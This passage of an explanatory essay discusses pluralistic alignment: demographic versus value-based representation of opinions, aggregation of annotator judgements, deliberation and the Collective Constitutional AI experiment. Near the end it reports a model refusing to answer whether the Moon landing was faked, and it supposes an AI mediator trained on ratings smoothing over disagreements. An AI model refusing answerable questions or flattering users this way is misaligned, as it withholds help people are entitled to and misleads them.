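| Qwen3-14B | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.276 | 0.315 | 0.396 |

Removing the demographic groups increased the error for every model, by 5% to 17%. On a smaller set of health and environment questions, removing them increased the error for three models but slightly reduced it for Mistral. However, in the main test, the version without groups kept about 60% to 70% of the full method's improvement over naming only the country. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging many different opinions, regardless of which people the model attributes them to.

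Keeping the groups but allowing only one opinion in each did more damage than removing the groups. This fits the evidence that people in the same group often disagree. The experiment does not show why the groups help. They may supply real knowledge about who thinks what, or they may just prompt the model to write more varied opinions. Attaching the opinions to randomly chosen groups would help distinguish these explanations.

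Another reason for doubt is that giving all groups equal weight worked slightly better than weighting them by population, with an error of 0.267 rather than 0.275 for Phi-3.5, for example. If the group predictions and population shares were accurate, population weights would have to work at least as well. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for larger groups, so equal weights reduced the influence of the worst predictions. The lower error doesn't show whether equal weights are fair.

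They also checked predictions for individual groups against survey respondents' answers, and writing several opinions reduced the average error from 0.381 to 0.267. But they didn't test whether predicting the national average for every group would do as well. The survey results for each group are also noisy, because splitting 1,000 people among 32 groups leaves only about 31 in each. The method is a reasonable source of rough national estimates where no survey exists, but it isn't yet good evidence of what a particular group thinks.

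### The case for representing a range

Whether a model should represent the distribution of people's values is a separate question from whether that distribution has been measured accurately. The argument that it should rests on the claims that people can reasonably disagree, that aggregation excludes some of their views, and that the people affected by a system have a legitimate claim to influence it.

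Residents can agree on every fact about the car ban and still disagree about the ban itself, because some care more about clean air and others about access. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes a class of questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Treating one side's answers to such a question as noise is a mistake. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the stronger claim that human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists for trading one off against another. The case for a range of values requires only that people can weigh the same considerations differently without being mistaken.

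The objection to preserving a range of values is that much disagreement doesn't come from differing values. Some annotators misread the item, some change their minds from one week to the next, and some are wrong about the facts. Sorensen and colleagues' definition runs into this problem because it counts an answer as reasonable if a significant share of people would agree with it, which, taken literally, could include a popular conspiracy theory. They allow developers to add restrictions, and they warn about false balance, where a weak position looks as credible as a strong one. They suggest, as one remedy, that the model state how much support each view has. The objection limits the argument for a range of values to questions that evidence can't settle, and someone still has to decide which questions those are.

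A model that always recommends the full ban is the clearest example of silencing. Four residents in ten never hear their own view from it, and neighbours who rely on the model may never hear that view either. Summaries can have the same effect. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that summaries written by language models systematically under-represent minority perspectives.

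Defenders of aggregation can reply that losing a vote isn't the same as being silenced. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* notes that majority rule can give even the losers reason to accept a result, particularly when there are many votes and they have other chances to win. That argument works for the residents who lose on cars but win on parks, but it is weak for the members of group B in the earlier example, who lost on all 30 contested comments. Describing a minority's view doesn't give it any influence either.

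The claim about standing is that people should have some say over systems that affect them, whatever their expertise. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* develops this into an authority model, in which annotators act something like a small legislature and their judgements bind the developer even when it disagrees. In the paper's other two models, annotators either apply the developer's own preferences to new cases (the extension model) or help the developer find out some fact (the evidence model). Annotators can plausibly have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to accept their decisions. A crowdsourcing pool that happens to be available meets neither condition.

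The same paper argues, however, that a company's property rights and reputation give it the main say over matters such as whether a chatbot sounds formal or excited. Sharing authority can also make it less clear who is responsible for harm, and a company could advertise its annotators' independence while controlling their decisions.

Standing gives people a claim to take part in a fair procedure, which may end in a single rule. A resident has a right to vote on the car ban, for example, but no right to a town centre that is 10% open to cars because 10% of residents want that. Standing is therefore a good argument for asking the public but a weak one for a range of outputs. The case for a range depends mainly on reasonable disagreement, and it is strongest when people ask a model for information or advice.

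### The case for a single standard

A moderation system has to remove a comment or leave it up, even when people disagree about whether it is offensive. Wu and Bodhwani accept that aggregation is useful when a system must choose an action, and most of the datasets behind this debate concern such decisions.

But developers sometimes overestimate how many decisions require a single answer. A platform can hide a comment from users who don't want to see it and leave it visible to others. Separate forums can have separate rules, and a chatbot can give different users different answers. Where only one answer is possible, the developer can keep the full distribution of judgements until the decision is made, then send close calls to a human moderator or apply different cut-offs to different kinds of harm. A developer who needs one decision therefore has good reason to use an aggregation rule, but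 not to discard the separate judgements before training.

Consistency is another reason for a single standard. If two people post the same comment in the same circumstances, the platform should treat them alike. Distributional pluralism breaks this rule by design. On the car ban, two users who asked the same question would get different recommendations 54% of the time (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²). That would be hard to defend in anything like an official decision. Sorensen and colleagues accept that random variation is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

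It is hard to decide which cases are alike. A reclaimed slur may be friendly from one person and an attack from another, so a rule based only on the words treats different cases as the same. Consistency is also a weaker objection to the other forms of pluralism. An Overton model can give everyone the same survey of views, and a steerable model can give the same answer to everyone who requests the same perspective. The objection applies again if a model adjusts its answers based on a guess about the user's race or religion, because two people who typed the same words would then get different answers for a reason neither of them chose.

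Some views also seem unfit for a model to repeat, however common they are. If 10% of a population thinks that a minority deserves violence, a distributionally pluralistic model would express that view in a tenth of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues suggest addressing this problem by limiting the model to a window of reasonable answers.

Such a limit gives power to whoever sets it, and a majority could use it to exclude a minority's views as harmful. Whether to exclude a view also depends on how the model is used. A researcher studying a prejudice that 10% of people hold needs the model to report 10%, not 0%. Wu and Bodhwani similarly distinguish learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Developers can keep a view out of a chatbot's recommendations without deleting it from the data.

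All three arguments for a single standard are strongest for enforcement, where the outcome binds people who didn't choose it. They give little reason for a chatbot to answer as if residents agree about cars. A large company will usually need both approaches, so training one model on one averaged preference and using it for everything is a practical mistake.

### Groups, values, reasons or people affected

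A developer who wants a model to represent a range of values has to decide what the range consists of. Most methods so far represent demographic groups. Censuses count these groups, so a developer can check whether a sample matches a population, but the groups are much less useful for describing opinions. Wu and Bodhwani argue that demographic attributes are best for defining and auditing a reference population, and that nobody should use them to assume a standard viewpoint for each group. Demographic Pluralism performed worse when it had only one opinion per group, which supports their argument.

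Values come closer than demographics to what people disagree about, and value profiles usually predicted individuals' ratings better. But two people can hold the same value and reach opposite conclusions. Concern for disabled people might lead one resident to support a car ban because it makes the streets safer for wheelchair users, and another to oppose it because some people can't reach the shops without a car.

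Asking annotators for their reasons would reveal that difference. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) point out that people can make the same choice between two responses for several conflicting reasons. In one of their examples, a user uses made-up words to describe a problem to a chatbot. Both responses ask for clarification, and the annotator prefers the longer one. A reward model might learn to favor longer responses, but the annotator explained that the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive.

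Grounded Constitutional AI turns annotators' reasons for their choices into written principles for a model to follow. A language model rewrites each reason as a general rule. The method then groups similar rules, summarises each group, and keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. It also adds principles from PRISM participants' statements about how AI should behave, because annotators rarely mention dangers that current models already avoid. The grouping of these statements is designed to keep smaller clusters of opinion in the result.

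People strongly preferred the resulting principles to a set that a language model had inferred from choices alone. The preferred set also included the general statements from PRISM, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reasons contributed. Models trained on the two sets had similar benchmark scores, though the one trained on the new set put more emphasis on ethics, safety and non-discrimination.

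The reasons people give for a choice aren't always the real ones. Most of Wu's secret swaps went unnoticed, so people may explain a choice they never made. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one kind of organisational decision, models that applied very different values reached similarly accurate answers. A model can therefore match a group's verdicts without matching its reasons, and its verdicts may differ from the group's on new cases.

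The people a decision affects are a different kind of unit from demographic groups, because they change with the question. The car ban affects shopkeepers, bus passengers and people who can't walk far, categories that a table of age, race and gender doesn't include. Grouping people by how a decision affects them fits the argument from standing better than grouping them by demographics. But it is harder to apply, because nobody has a complete list of the people a general-purpose chatbot affects, and those people may disagree among themselves.

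Demographic groups are a poor main unit of representation, though they are still useful for checking who is missing. A chatbot explaining a dispute should organise its answer around reasons, because a user learns more from an argument about access than from hearing what older women think. When the result is a binding rule, the people it affects have a stronger claim to take part in making it.

### Deliberation and public rule-making

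Every method of counting preferences takes people's answers as they are. Supporters of deliberative democracy think people must exchange reasons first for a decision to be legitimate. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) traces this idea to the philosophers John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. Habermas argued that discussion lets the better argument prevail over coercion and bargaining power. This suits annotation in at least one respect, because some annotators have no settled view of the item in front of them and a discussion would give them a chance to form one. A resident who has never thought about wheelchair access might also change their mind after hearing from someone who depends on it.

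*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* cites research from 2010 that found people more willing to deliberate about policy than is commonly assumed. A bigger difficulty is that thousands of people can't hold one conversation. Some researchers therefore use AI to mediate discussions, and others have proposed software agents that take part on each citizen's behalf. An agent that predicts what a citizen would think has the same weakness as a model that predicts an annotator's label. It can also repeat the citizen's old opinion but can't determine whether a good argument would have changed it.

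*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* warns that the values behind good discussion, such as equal voice and giving reasons, may clash with people's preference for validation and avoiding conflict. An AI mediator trained on its users' ratings could learn to smooth over the disagreements it is supposed to bring out.

Collective Constitutional AI is a simpler alternative in which the public writes and votes on principles for the model. It builds on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model uses written principles, called a constitution, to judge which of two responses is better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such principles much more easily than crowdworkers' choices.

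In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues ran the experiment with 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region. The survey company couldn't balance the sample by race, and the team screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that training couldn't meet, 275 statements remained.

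Polis sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, without using their demographics. The team then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

group-aware consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

Suppose 90% of one group and 20% of a group half its size agree with a statement. Two thirds of all participants support it, so it would win a majority vote, but it scores only 0.18. The lowest score that made it into the constitution was about 0.72, which takes roughly 85% agreement in both groups. This protects each group from rules it strongly dislikes, but it also means the constitution contains only what nearly everybody accepts and doesn't address questions that split people 60–30–10.

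The team chose enough statements to match the 95 distinct ideas in the constitution that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had written itself. About half of the concepts overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions:

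| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Social bias (BBQ, nine categories) | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |
| Match with US political opinion | 2–3 points lower for every political group | 2–3 points higher for every political group |

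Public involvement therefore didn't measurably reduce ability or helpfulness. The paper also reports a small difference in harmlessness ratings, but it labels these scores inconsistently, so it isn't clear which model did better. A gap of that size would mean people preferred one model about 53% of the time.

On political questions, the model that followed the public's rules resembled the public less than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions, in line with the public's demand for impartiality. Participants apparently wanted a chatbot to answer differently from how they would answer themselves, which is a serious problem for treating distributional pluralism as a general goal. The same model was more willing to answer questions that evidence can settle. Asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained why the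 scientific consensus is that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model follows its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. "Be impartial" and "prevent harm" may both have 90% support, but most difficult cases require choosing between them. The public can agree on the wording of the principles and still have no say in how the model interprets them. The sample also came from one country, and the researchers trained only one model for each constitution, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

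*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticises the process for offering no formal guarantees and suggests treating the choice of a constitution as an election with many winners. Scoring each statement separately can fill all 95 places with statements that everyone mildly likes. A proportional rule would give a minority with 30% of the participants a say over about 28 of the 95, including some that the majority dislikes. This would be fairer to the minority but would probably leave the model with more contradictions to resolve.

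*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies don't seem to have meaningfully adopted any of the efforts at public rule-making, including the experiments in collective decision-making that OpenAI funded. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the researchers chose the participants, moderated the statements and set the level of agreement a statement needed to be included. The participants would have authority in the sense that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* describes only if a company committed to using their rules before seeing them.
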